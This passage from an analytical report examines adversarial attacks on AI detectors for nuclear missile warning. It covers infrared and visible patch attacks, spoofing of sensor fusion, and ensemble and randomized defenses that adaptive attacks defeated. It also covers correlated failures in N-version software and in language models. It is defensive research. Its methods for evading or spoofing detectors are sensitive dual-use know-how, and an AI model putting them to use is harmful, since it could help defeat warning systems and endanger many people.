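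Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, tested infrared alongside visible light, which is closer to the sensing used in missile warning. They designed patches to be worn on a pedestrian's clothing, with outlines that both kinds of camera could detect. On 120 image pairs, the patches hid the person from both detectors 73.3 percent of the time with one widely used detection model and 69.2 percent with another. Ordinary shapes such as circles and squares succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. In physical tests with a person standing four meters away, the success rate was 73.5 percent from the front and 46.5 percent from an angle of 30 degrees.

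The attackers did not need to know how the detectors worked, but they had to try many shapes and read the detectors' confidence scores. A foreign state would have to run that search on a stand-in detector.

Some fused detectors resist patches fairly well. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (September 2026) reports that an earlier patch for visible and infrared cameras fooled one fused detector in 24 to 55 percent of cases across four datasets. When the patch weakened one sensor's evidence, the other often provided enough to find the target. Yang and colleagues found near-total failures, perhaps because their attacker could change every pixel of an input, while a patch covers only part of a target.

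The same paper found that the fused detector was much weaker against attacks that made the infrared and visible evidence appear in different places. A warning system faces a similar problem when it matches a booster's plume to a warhead's later radar echo. If a fused model fails to match the two tracks, it might discard both. Separate detectors would still give officers two reports, even if nobody could immediately tell whether they concerned the same missile.

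Those experiments all tested attacks meant to hide something. Khan and colleagues also simulated spoofing, combining an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create phantom objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence. They found that few of the studies they reviewed had tested attacks on fusion.

There seems to be no public study of attacks on infrared and radar together, in missile warning or elsewhere. In the driving and pedestrian experiments, both sensors were close to the target and observed the same surface at the same moment, which made it easier for one change to affect both. A missile's plume and warhead do not give the two sensors a shared surface. The experiments show that using sensors with different physics is not enough protection if both detectors depend on a property that the attacker controls. For missile warning, the best candidates for such a property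 are the flight path and the launch of a real but harmless rocket.

They also show why testing an infrared detector and a radar detector separately would not be enough. For this reason, the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) recommends measuring robustness against the sensors together.

### Chinese research on fused recognition

China now has both infrared warning satellites and large warning radars, so it could require confirmation from both. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an April article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, Richter and Tom (2026) argue that it probably does not. They worry that a fused verdict can make it hard to trace a detection to a particular kind of sensor. Under time pressure, operators might then rely on one high-confidence output instead of waiting for two independent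 assessments to agree.

Richter and Tom's most direct evidence is technical research. Xue Guibin and colleagues, affiliated with the Korla missile test complex, proposed fusing data from several sensors to make missile detection faster and more automatic. In papers from 2017 and 2018, other researchers with military affiliations used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into a single output. Richter and Tom also cite Chinese analysts who expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

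Three sources add evidence that the Chinese military values speed. A 2020 military textbook treats rapid response as a priority and rarely mentions false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that their writers worried mainly about missed detections. An official publication praised a research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

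Some of their evidence supports the opposite conclusion. An expert writing in the military's newspaper in 2021 cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed in 2024 that humans should remain in control of nuclear decisions, though a human who receives only a fused verdict has no second source to check it against.

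Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion does not rule out dual phenomenology and that it is difficult to assess China's requirements with high confidence. They suggest three signs that would make separate confirmation more likely:

- Fused results only advise or support, and are not the basis for a decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Leaders discuss the risk of false alarms more, which could lead to political or regulatory safeguards.

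They found little sign of any of these in Chinese publications.

The article's argument is good on the risk of fusion but weaker on what China does. The fusion papers are several years old and describe research designs, not the procedure for reporting an attack to Chinese leaders. Recognizing a missile quickly is also useful for missile defense, where a mistaken verdict might waste an interceptor but would not start a nuclear war. The lack of public discussion is weak evidence, since the United States doesn't publish the text of its own rule either. NORAD's Pathfinder also fuses data from hundreds of sensors, and nobody takes this as proof that the United States has abandoned separate confirmation. The article supports a warning about where Chinese practice could go, but its summary's claim that China "likely lacks" the safeguard is too confident.

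The sign about separate algorithms would be the most useful for any country, because it concerns what the system can do rather than what officials say about it. A state could use fusion to track missiles and still show officers separate infrared and radar verdicts that the fused model had not influenced.

### An algorithm that argues for restraint

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes using AI to challenge an alarm instead of confirming it. His algorithm would look for evidence that a reported attack is not happening and present that evidence to decision-makers. Engineers would train it on past false alerts and warning failures, and it would draw on "other diverse perspectives" beyond technical analysis.

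His main examples are two officers who chose restraint in 1983. Petrov dismissed the five-missile alarm, and Leonard Perroots, an American general, did not raise readiness when parts of the Soviet armed forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. Only Petrov's case involved a false missile warning. Perroots had the different task of interpreting intelligence about an adversary's forces.

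Whether the algorithm adds an independent check depends on its data, which Sankaran does not specify. If it used only the satellite and radar data behind the original alarm, it could catch errors of interpretation, for instance by detecting that the sun was at the right angle to produce a glint. But it could not reveal that someone had falsified the data before they arrived. It would have the same limits as voting among models that share their data.

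The check would be more independent if the algorithm had evidence from outside the warning sensors and their communication links. That evidence could include direct reports from sensor sites over separate links, like those that helped end the 1979 alarm. It could also include intelligence on whether the supposed attacker had prepared its forces, though a surprise attack might involve few visible preparations.

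The algorithm would also be difficult to train, because serious false alarms are rare and the known ones had very different causes. A model trained on them might recognize a repeat of a past error but miss a new kind. It would also have no known deliberate spoofs to learn from.

An adversary could evade such an algorithm by making a real attack resemble a past false alarm. If the algorithm had learned from Petrov's case to treat a warning of a few missiles as an error, an attacker could begin with a few missiles aimed at the command system. The danger would be greatest if the algorithm could veto a warning. If it only showed officers its reasons and the source of each piece of evidence, they could check whether those reasons depended on the same data as the alarm.

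## Ensembles of diverse models

An algorithm that looks for evidence against an alarm provides a second assessment of the same data. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision. This usually improves accuracy on ordinary inputs, because combining models that make different mistakes can cancel out some of the errors, but an adversary looks for inputs on which the models make the same mistake.

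### Averaging and voting

Each model in an ensemble typically gives a probability for every possible answer. If *F*ₖ is the list of probabilities from model *k*, and there are *K* models, then the average is

*F* = (*F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*_K) / *K*

and the answer with the highest average wins. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, describe this as a common way to build an ensemble. In a majority vote, each model names one answer, so a very confident model counts for no more than a hesitant one.

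To illustrate voting, suppose engineers start with the invented rule *b* + *m* ≥ 10, which adds a hot spot's brightness and movement. They then add two rules that weigh these features differently, 2*b* + *m* ≥ 15 and *b* + 2*m* ≥ 15, and declare an attack when at least two of the three rules are met.

| Event (*b*, *m*) | *b* + *m* ≥ 10 | 2*b* + *m* ≥ 15 | *b* + 2*m* ≥ 15 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
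| Typical missile (8, 7) | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Sunlit cloud (7, 1) | No attack | Attack | No attack | No attack |
| Dim, fast missile (2, 9) | Attack | No attack | Attack | Attack |
| Dim, slow missile (4, 5) | No attack | No attack | No attack | No attack |
| Typical missile, altered (5.4, 4.4) | No attack | Attack | No attack | No attack |

The vote corrects two of the second rule's three mistakes, those on the cloud and on the dim, fast missile. It still misses the dim, slow missile, because all three rules miss it. In the last row, an evader has reduced both features of the typical missile by 2.6 points, just enough to evade the original rule, and the ensemble misses the missile too. Evading all three rules takes only slightly different reductions, 3.1 points in brightness and 2.1 in movement.

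An ensemble gives one output for each input, so it has its own decision boundary no matter how many models it contains. An adversary who knows the models and the combining rule can treat the ensemble as a single detector and look for the smallest change that crosses that boundary. The defender hopes that the combined boundary lies farther from real missiles than any single model's does. But one change to a missile's plume alters the input to every model that uses the satellite data, whereas infrared and radar at least measure different things.

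### Training models to differ

Models trained separately on the same examples often end up alike, so researchers have tried training them with a penalty for similarity. They tested the four methods below on small photographs or handwritten digits, not on missile sensor data.

Pang and colleagues trained models with a penalty for ranking the wrong answers similarly. For a photograph of a cat, every model should still rank "cat" first, but one might rank "dog" second and another "truck". An attacker who pushes all the models away from "cat" would then tend to push them toward different mistakes. This method doesn't suit a detector with only two verdicts, because each input has just one wrong answer and every model must rank it second. Engineers would first have to train the models to sort events into more categories, such as missile types, space launches and fires.

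Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalized models for being vulnerable to the same changes. During training, a quantity called the loss, *J*, measures how wrong a model's output is. Its gradient with respect to the input, *g*, points in the direction of change that raises the loss fastest, which is the direction an attacker wants. The similarity between the gradients of models *i* and *j* is the cosine of the angle between them:

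CS(*i*, *j*) = (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ) / (|*g*ᵢ| |*g*ⱼ|)

A value of 1 means that the same small change does the most harm to both models. A value of 0 means that the worst change for one has no immediate effect on the other, and −1 means that it helps the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi combined these values into one penalty, the gradient alignment loss:

GAL = log Σ exp(CS(*i*, *j*)), summed over all pairs of models

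This behaves like a smooth version of the largest similarity in the ensemble, so training works hardest on the two models that are most alike. For *N* models, the quantity to minimize is

(*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*_N) / *N* + λ · GAL

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second rewards differences between the models. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and raising it makes the ensemble more robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

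By this measure the three invented rules are a poor ensemble, with similarities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80. These figures would be hard to lower much, because any sensible rule has to treat a brighter, faster spot as more like a missile. The models in a learned detector with thousands of features can differ more, but they must still agree on whatever really distinguishes a missile.

Kariyappa and Qureshi were defending against transfer attacks, which are built on one model and used against another. Their attacker knew the training data and the models' design but not the trained models themselves, and built its attacks on a substitute. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories, the penalty raised accuracy under the most damaging attack from 8.6 to 50.0 percent. When the attacker could make changes three times as large, the penalty raised accuracy only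 from 3.2 to 11.7 percent. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9 to 84.0 percent.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses shared vulnerabilities more directly. The method creates images that look like one thing to a person but produce the internal signals of something else in one of the models. It then trains the other models to label those images by how they look. Of the attacks that fooled one model, 3 to 6 percent also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70 percent under the penalty from Pang and colleagues. But the method gives the models different weaknesses without removing them, and the researchers acknowledged that the ensemble's robustness was "still quite low" against an attacker with full access.

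*TRS* (2021) explains why misaligned gradients are not enough to prevent attacks from transferring between models. A gradient describes a model only near one input. If the gradients change sharply, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that run close together, so a slightly larger change to the input crosses both. The paper proves that misaligned gradients guarantee low transfer when the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly. Its training method therefore penalizes both similarity between the models' gradients and large gradients near each example.

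The paper compared all four methods on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full access. The figures show robust accuracy, the share of altered images classified correctly when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 1 or 2 percent of the brightness range.

| Training method | Changes up to 1 percent | Changes up to 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Differing wrong answers (Pang and colleagues) | 9.0 | 0.1 |
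| Misaligned gradients (Kariyappa and Qureshi) | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Separate vulnerabilities (DVERGE) | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| Misaligned gradients and smoothness (TRS) | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The methods improved over these two years, but the best of them still failed on about 85 percent of images when the attacker could make 2 percent changes. This figure comes from the method's own developers, who had less reason than an opponent to keep looking for a better attack.

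### Tests by attackers who know the defense

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining several weak defenses makes a strong one. It compared defenses by distortion, the overall size of the change to an input needed to fool them.

In one test, researchers combined three detectors of altered images, developed by separate groups, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. This rule is the hardest to evade because the attacker has to fool every detector. The average distortion needed rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small for a person to notice. The attacker's job was easier because an image built to fool just one of the detectors also fooled another between 18 and 96 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

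Another of the defenses combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained to separate categories that attacks often confuse. Its designers expected an altered image to make the models disagree, which would reveal the attack. For every image they tried, Warren He and colleagues found an alteration that made the generalist and all the relevant specialists agree on the same wrong answer. The distortion was 81 percent higher than for a single classifier but still small. In a warning center, disagreement among models would be a useful sign that something unfamiliar had happened by accident, but agreement would be much weaker evidence that an input is genuine if an adversary knows the models.

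In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defenses, including three ensembles, that had passed peer review at leading conferences. All thirteen did much worse than their developers had reported. Pang and colleagues had claimed 48.4 percent robust accuracy for their ensemble, but much of that came from stopping the attack too early. Running the same kind of attack for longer, with larger steps, reduced accuracy to 10 percent. Repeating it and adding a different kind of attack reduced accuracy to zero.

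The second ensemble gave each model a different yes-or-no task, so that the pattern of answers would work like an error-correcting code. Its robust accuracy fell from a claimed 57 percent to under 5 percent. The third took a majority vote among three models that stored their numbers at different precisions, and its accuracy fell to 1.5 percent. The attack on it averaged the three models' outputs even though the defense counted votes, so voting gave little more protection than averaging would have.

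*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) also found that ensembles whose models receive differently transformed copies of an image were less robust to adaptive attacks than expected.

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a version of the idea that uses one network instead of several. The network receives noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, and the defense combines predictions from different layers using a rule that limits the influence of any one overconfident layer. They claimed robust accuracy of 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred categories, and the defense had withstood a respected set of standard attacks.

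In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first reran the standard attacks on the released code and measured accuracies of 62 and 48 percent. They then found that the noise and the combining rule were hiding the gradient that the attacks rely on for direction. When they averaged out the noise and built attacks against a simpler version that combined layers by a plain average, accuracy fell to 11 and 14 percent.

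| Ensemble defense | Images | Claimed robust accuracy | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing wrong answers | CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 0 |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57 | Under 5 |
| Mixed-precision vote | CIFAR-10 | 13.5* | 1.5 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10 | 72 | 11 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100 | 48 | 14 |

*The developers allowed changes about three times as large as in the re-test.

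The last two comparisons also have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, and the claimed 72 percent came from larger models that the developers hadn't released. The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the rules allowed. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

By then, some researchers had stopped relying on diversity alone. *LOTOS* (2024) describes a method designed to make corresponding layers in different models respond to different patterns. Both it and the review of ensemble defenses in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describe methods that add adversarial training, which teaches a model to label attacked examples correctly. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is the only defense of this experimental kind that later attacks have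 not broken. As of October 2026, no ensemble that depends only on diversity seems to have kept high robust accuracy in an independent adaptive test.

These tests gave the attacker a copy of every model and control over every pixel. A foreign state would probably have neither, so the results against transfer attacks are more relevant to missile warning, and they are also more encouraging. But a state that learned the defender's training method could train a substitute model the same way, and stealing the models once would put it in the same position as the attackers who succeeded in these tests.

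### When independently built versions fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote among their outputs. The teams don't share code, so it seemed reasonable to expect their programs to fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why they generally will not. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a given input defeats a version picked at random from all the versions that teams might have written. If two teams really work independently, the chance that this input defeats both of their versions is θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²], and since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]²,

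P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is what an engineer would calculate by assuming independent failures. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that θ is 0.5 for 1 percent of inputs and 0.001 for the rest. The average version then fails on 0.599 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, the probability that two versions both fail on the same input would be 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or about 0.0025, which is about 70 times as high. The two versions' errors have a correlation of about 0.41, even though the versions were developed independently.

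Majority voting doesn't help this ensemble much either. If failures were independent, a majority of three versions would be wrong about once in 9,300 inputs. The actual rate is about once in 200, barely better than a single version's rate of once in 167. Nearly all the remaining errors come from the hard inputs, where each version is as likely to be wrong as right, so the majority is wrong half the time even with more voters. When the versions choose between two verdicts, a majority vote is worse than a single version on any input with θ above 0.5.

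An adversary that can recognize the hard inputs will use only those. Two versions then fail together 25 percent of the time, about 7,000 times the estimate that assumes independent failures. If the adversary also has good copies of the versions in service, it can test each hard input on them beforehand and keep those that defeat every version. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) argues more generally that researchers developed the usual measures of diversity for ordinary inputs, and that the assumptions behind those measures fail once an attacker chooses the inputs.

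*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a problem close to missile warning. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Different programmers had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

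Algirdas Avižienis and other supporters of N-version programming objected that the programmers were students, that the problem was small, and that the experiment had not followed the development rules meant to keep versions different. Knight and Leveson replied convincingly in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had never denied that using several versions could improve reliability. The critics may still be right that professionals working under stricter rules would share fewer errors, but a defender would have to show this for its own detectors, because the formula gives no reason to assume it.

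### Correlated errors in large models

Studies of large language models provide newer evidence, on a much larger scale, about whether separately built models make similar mistakes. The results bear only on that issue, because the models answered questions rather than reading sensor data, and nobody in the studies was trying to deceive them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on a public set of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. Agreement was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, which makes it harder to build a diverse ensemble from the best models available.

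*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an October test of fifteen models in which a majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If the errors of fifteen models were independent, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time even if each model were right only 75 percent of the time.

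When models agree on an answer, their confidence isn't a reliable sign that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested one OpenAI model and three Anthropic models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong, and when models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it. The sample is too small to say how common this is, and the paper describes the comparison as exploratory.

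### Training on the same simulated attacks

No country has ever detected a large nuclear missile attack, so engineers need simulations to train a detector to recognize one. Real measurements of missile tests, space launches and regional wars can help, but they include few examples of many missiles at once and probably none of an enemy trying to hide them. Simulating those cases requires assumptions about how bright each engine is, how fast each missile climbs and which tricks the enemy might use.

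Any error in those assumptions can affect every model that learns from them. Suppose the simulator never produces a missile that is both dim and slow. Engineers could train five models with different designs and heavy penalties for similarity, and all five might still learn that dim, slow objects are harmless. Eckhardt and Lee's θ would then be close to 1 for such a missile. At 0.95, all five models would miss it 77 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if θ were 0.5. The penalties described above can't correct this, because they compare the models only at or near the training examples, and there are none in that region.

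Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem if the test attacks came from the same simulator. The ensemble would score well, and its models would disagree in plausible ways on difficult cases. An adversary who obtained the simulator, or guessed what its developers knew about foreign missiles, could look for the gaps without seeing a detector.

A second simulator could help a good deal, and a result from Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, shows how much. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions built by different methods, A and B, so that each input has two difficulties:

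P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions do better than independent ones would.

Suppose again that 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method. If the same inputs are hard for both, both versions fail on one input in 400. If no input is hard for both, both versions fail on about one in 91,000. But if half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, both versions fail on about one in 800, which is still half the rate without diversity. Most of the benefit therefore depends on removing the last of the overlap, and an adversary would search for any inputs that are still hard for both.

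Two simulators would overlap if both relied on the same intelligence about an adversary's missiles. They would be more useful if their developers deliberately made different assumptions, with one group modeling the missiles that intelligence reports describe and another modeling any missile that physics allows. The second group would simulate many attacks that will never happen, which could make its models more prone to false alarms.

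Giving the models different features could also reduce the overlap. One model might use only how a plume's brightness changes over time, and another only the shape of its path. A dimmer engine would then affect the first much more than the second. Both would still fail if the satellite detected nothing, or if an intruder altered the data before it reached the models.

Separate teams are probably the weakest of these measures when used alone, since Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and their programs still failed on the same inputs. The teams' models would differ more if each team chose its own simulator, features and definition of an attack. Secrecy makes this harder, because few organizations have access to the data and the people in them may have trained together. A defender could at least measure how much the models' failures overlap by having another group build a new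 simulator that none of the models has learned from, and counting how many of its attacks all the models miss.

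## Choosing the detector at random

An ensemble runs all of its models on every event, so an adversary with copies of them can calculate the verdict before launching. Randomized selection instead draws one detector at random from a set for each decision. The adversary may then know every detector and the odds of drawing it, but not which one will assess its missile. This helps only if the detectors have different blind spots. There seems to be no public test of randomized selection on a missile-warning system. The mathematics applies to any kind of data, but most experiments used photographs.

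### A secret draw from a known set

Suppose a defender has *k* detectors and gives each an equal chance. The attacker studies all of them and commits to one input, such as a missile with a certain engine and flight path, before the defender makes the draw. An input in the blind spots of *j* detectors succeeds with probability *j*/*k*. If no input fools more than *m* of them, then

P(one attempt succeeds) ≤ *m* / *k*

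The same attacker would succeed every time against a single known detector with a blind spot. But if one input fools every detector, *m* equals *k* and choosing at random doesn't help. This could easily happen with five detectors trained on the same faulty simulator.

For example, if a defender picks one of five detectors at random and the attacker's best input fools two of them, a single evasion attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time. With ten objects, the result depends on the attacker's goal and how often the defender draws a new detector.

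| Adversary's aim | New draw for each object | One draw for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all ten missiles | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| Cause at least one false alarm with ten identical spoofs | 0.994 | 0.4 |

The figures in the first column are 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and 1 − 0.6¹⁰. They hold if every object fools exactly two detectors, the draws are independent and secret, and the spoofer's failures don't alert anyone.

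Drawing a detector more often helps against a raid, because an evader needs every attempt to succeed, but it makes spoofing easier, because a spoofer needs only one success. Drawing once for all ten objects doesn't reliably stop a spoofer either, because the spoofer can send objects of different designs. If one design fools the first two detectors, another the next two and a third the last, sending all three guarantees a false alarm.

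An attacker may benefit from hiding only part of a raid, because a defender who sees just a few missiles may take the alarm for a false one. If the defender drew a new detector at random for each missile, it would detect six of the ten on average, but three or fewer about 5 percent of the time. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles.

The defender must also decide whether to make a new draw each time a sensor looks at the same object. The older American infrared satellites swept the earth every ten seconds, so they could observe a missile's plume more than twenty times. If every sweep used a new draw, a missile that fooled two of the five detectors would almost certainly trigger at least one report, and so would a harmless object built to fool two detectors. Officers could require reports from most of the sweeps, but over many draws this gives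 nearly the same answer as a majority vote among the five detectors.

### When a draw beats the best single detector

The mathematical case for randomizing depends on what the attacker can do and the penalty for each attempt. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a random mixture of two classifiers can outperform any single fixed one. Their attacker doesn't randomize and is penalized for each input it alters. The defender mixes its original classifier with the one that does best against the optimal attack on the original.

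Suppose an attacker gains 1 from a successful attack and loses 0.2 by altering an input, and the defender uses its original detector 90 percent of the time and a second detector otherwise. An attack that fools only the second detector succeeds 10 percent of the time, so its expected gain of 0.1 is less than the 0.2 loss. An attack that fools only the original now succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of always. Randomizing therefore reduces the danger from attacks on the original detector without making attacks on the second worthwhile. A penalty like this might restrain a spoofer who fears exposure, but it would hardly deter a state that has already decided to start a nuclear war.

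Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the penalty and let the attacker randomize too. In their example, put in warning terms, events are points on a line. Half are harmless and lie at 0, and the rest are attacks, equally likely to lie at −1 or 1. The adversary can move any event by up to 1. One detector reports an attack only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. An adversary who knows which detector is in use can make it wrong about every event.

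If the defender picks one of the two detectors by coin flip, the error rate falls to 75 percent. A harmless event moved to either side fools only one detector, so it causes a false alarm half the time. A real attack moved to 0 still fools both, so it is always missed.

The attacker can also flip a coin, moving harmless events left or right at random so that the defender can't prepare for one direction. Neither side can then do better by changing its odds, which game theorists call a mixed Nash equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues proved that the general game always has at least an approximate equilibrium of this kind. A defender at such an equilibrium can let the attacker learn its detectors and their odds, as long as the draw stays secret.

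Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers beats the better one. Let η₁ and η₂ be their error rates under attack. Let *S* be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing helps only if *S* is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best odds are then 50–50, and the error rate under attack is

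η = (η₁ + η₂ − *S*) / 2

For example, if two detectors fail under attack on 50 and 60 percent of inputs and *S* is 30 percent, the mixture fails on 40 percent. If transfer is strong and *S* is 5 percent, the defender should always use the better detector. A second detector that fails more than twice as often as the first never helps.

For larger sets of detectors, they also found that the mixture's error rate can't be lower than the smallest value of η*ᵢ*/*i*, with the detectors ordered from most to least robust. For five detectors that each fail on half of all inputs, this limit is 10 percent. The mixture can reach it only if the detectors' weaknesses overlap very little, and Dbouk and Shanbhag note that transfer makes this very difficult in practice. Their proofs allow any bounded set of changes to the input, so the condition would also hold for physical changes to a missile.

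Unequal odds can be better when the attacker must choose a general method without knowing which individual inputs it will work on. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reduces the game to a table of known attacks and defenses and finds the odds by linear programming. For example, if a dim engine evades detector A 80 percent of the time and detector B 20 percent, while an unusual flight path evades A 20 percent of the time and B 60 percent, then using A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise limits both methods to 44 percent. If the defender always used B, the attacker could succeed 60 percent of the time by choosing the unusual flight path. The calculation covers only the attacks in the table, and an adversary would look for one that isn't listed.

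### Fixed rules that do as well

The five detectors in the first example could instead decide by majority vote. If no input fools more than two of them, the majority is always right, so evasion and spoofing never succeed. Against the random draw, they succeed 40 percent of the time.

If an input can fool three of the five detectors, a random draw fails 60 percent of the time against either evasion or spoofing, and a majority vote always fails. The defender could instead report an attack whenever at least two detectors do. This rule stops all evasion, because two detectors still recognize every altered missile, but it lets all spoofing through. If evasion and spoofing are equally common, it fails 50 percent of the time, which is better than the random draw. Requiring four reports would stop all spoofing but let all evasion through.

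Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues proved a more general result in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023), that for any randomized classifier with two possible answers, some fixed classifier does at least as well under attack. The five-detector example shows why, because choosing at random whether to require one, two, three, four or five reports gives the same error rate as choosing a detector at random. At least one of those five fixed rules must do no worse than their average.

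This result doesn't contradict the proof by Pinot and colleagues, because it assumes no penalty for altering an input. It also doesn't guarantee that the fixed rule will be useful. In the example with points on a line, requiring both detectors to report an attack would lower the error rate from 75 to 50 percent, but only because the two detectors never report an attack on the same input, which means the system would never issue a warning. A warning center would have to set separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms, since a single error rate can hide this problem.

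Randomization can have an advantage when there are more than two answers. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to study this case in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and concluded that a random choice can be crucial to robustness. In an invented example, a detector sorts events into missiles, space launches and fires, which are equally common. An adversary can make any two kinds look identical, but not all three at once.

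A fixed detector has to favor one kind of event for each of the three ambiguous appearances. It can favor at most one kind over both of its lookalikes, so the adversary can make it wrong about at least two-thirds of events. A detector that flips a coin between the two possible kinds is wrong half the time. But randomizing loses this advantage if officers only need to know whether an event is a missile. A fixed rule that treats both ambiguous missile appearances as harmless then errs on one-third of events, although it misses every disguised missile. The opposite rule catches every missile but raises false alarms on the other two-thirds of events.

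### How standard tests overstated the protection

Pinot and colleagues also tested their idea on photographs. They used adversarial training to make one model robust, trained a second on images that fooled the first, and chose between them at random. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 42 to 55 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 83 to 80 percent. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 26 to 40 percent. The attacks accounted for the random draw, and the researchers calculated the exact average over both models rather than estimating it from samples.

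Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the gain came from a weakness in the test. The standard attack looks for a change that increases the two models' average loss. The result can be a compromise that fools neither model, even when another change of the same size would fool one of them. They designed an attack that accounts for each model individually and ran it on pairs built by the same method.

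| Images | Single robust model | Random pair, standard attack | Random pair, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The figures are robust accuracies in percent, for changes of up to about 3 percent of the brightness range per pixel, or half that for ImageNet. Under the new attack, every pair did worse than the single model it was meant to improve. This held for five network designs on CIFAR-10, with two ways of measuring the size of a change. Running the standard attack from more starting points did not reveal the problem.

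The pairs used the first model about 90 percent of the time. The second model was almost defenseless against attacks aimed at it, so according to the later formula it could hardly have helped. On CIFAR-10, mixing the two would have been worthwhile only if, on more than about 46 percent of the images, the attacker could fool each model separately but not both with the same change.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also drew at random from three models trained by DVERGE, the method that gives each model different vulnerabilities. Each model resisted about 87 percent of the attacks built against the others. The random draw had a robust accuracy of 43.4 percent under the standard attack but only 14.9 percent under the new one. The low transfer between the models did not make up for how easily an attacker could fool each one directly.

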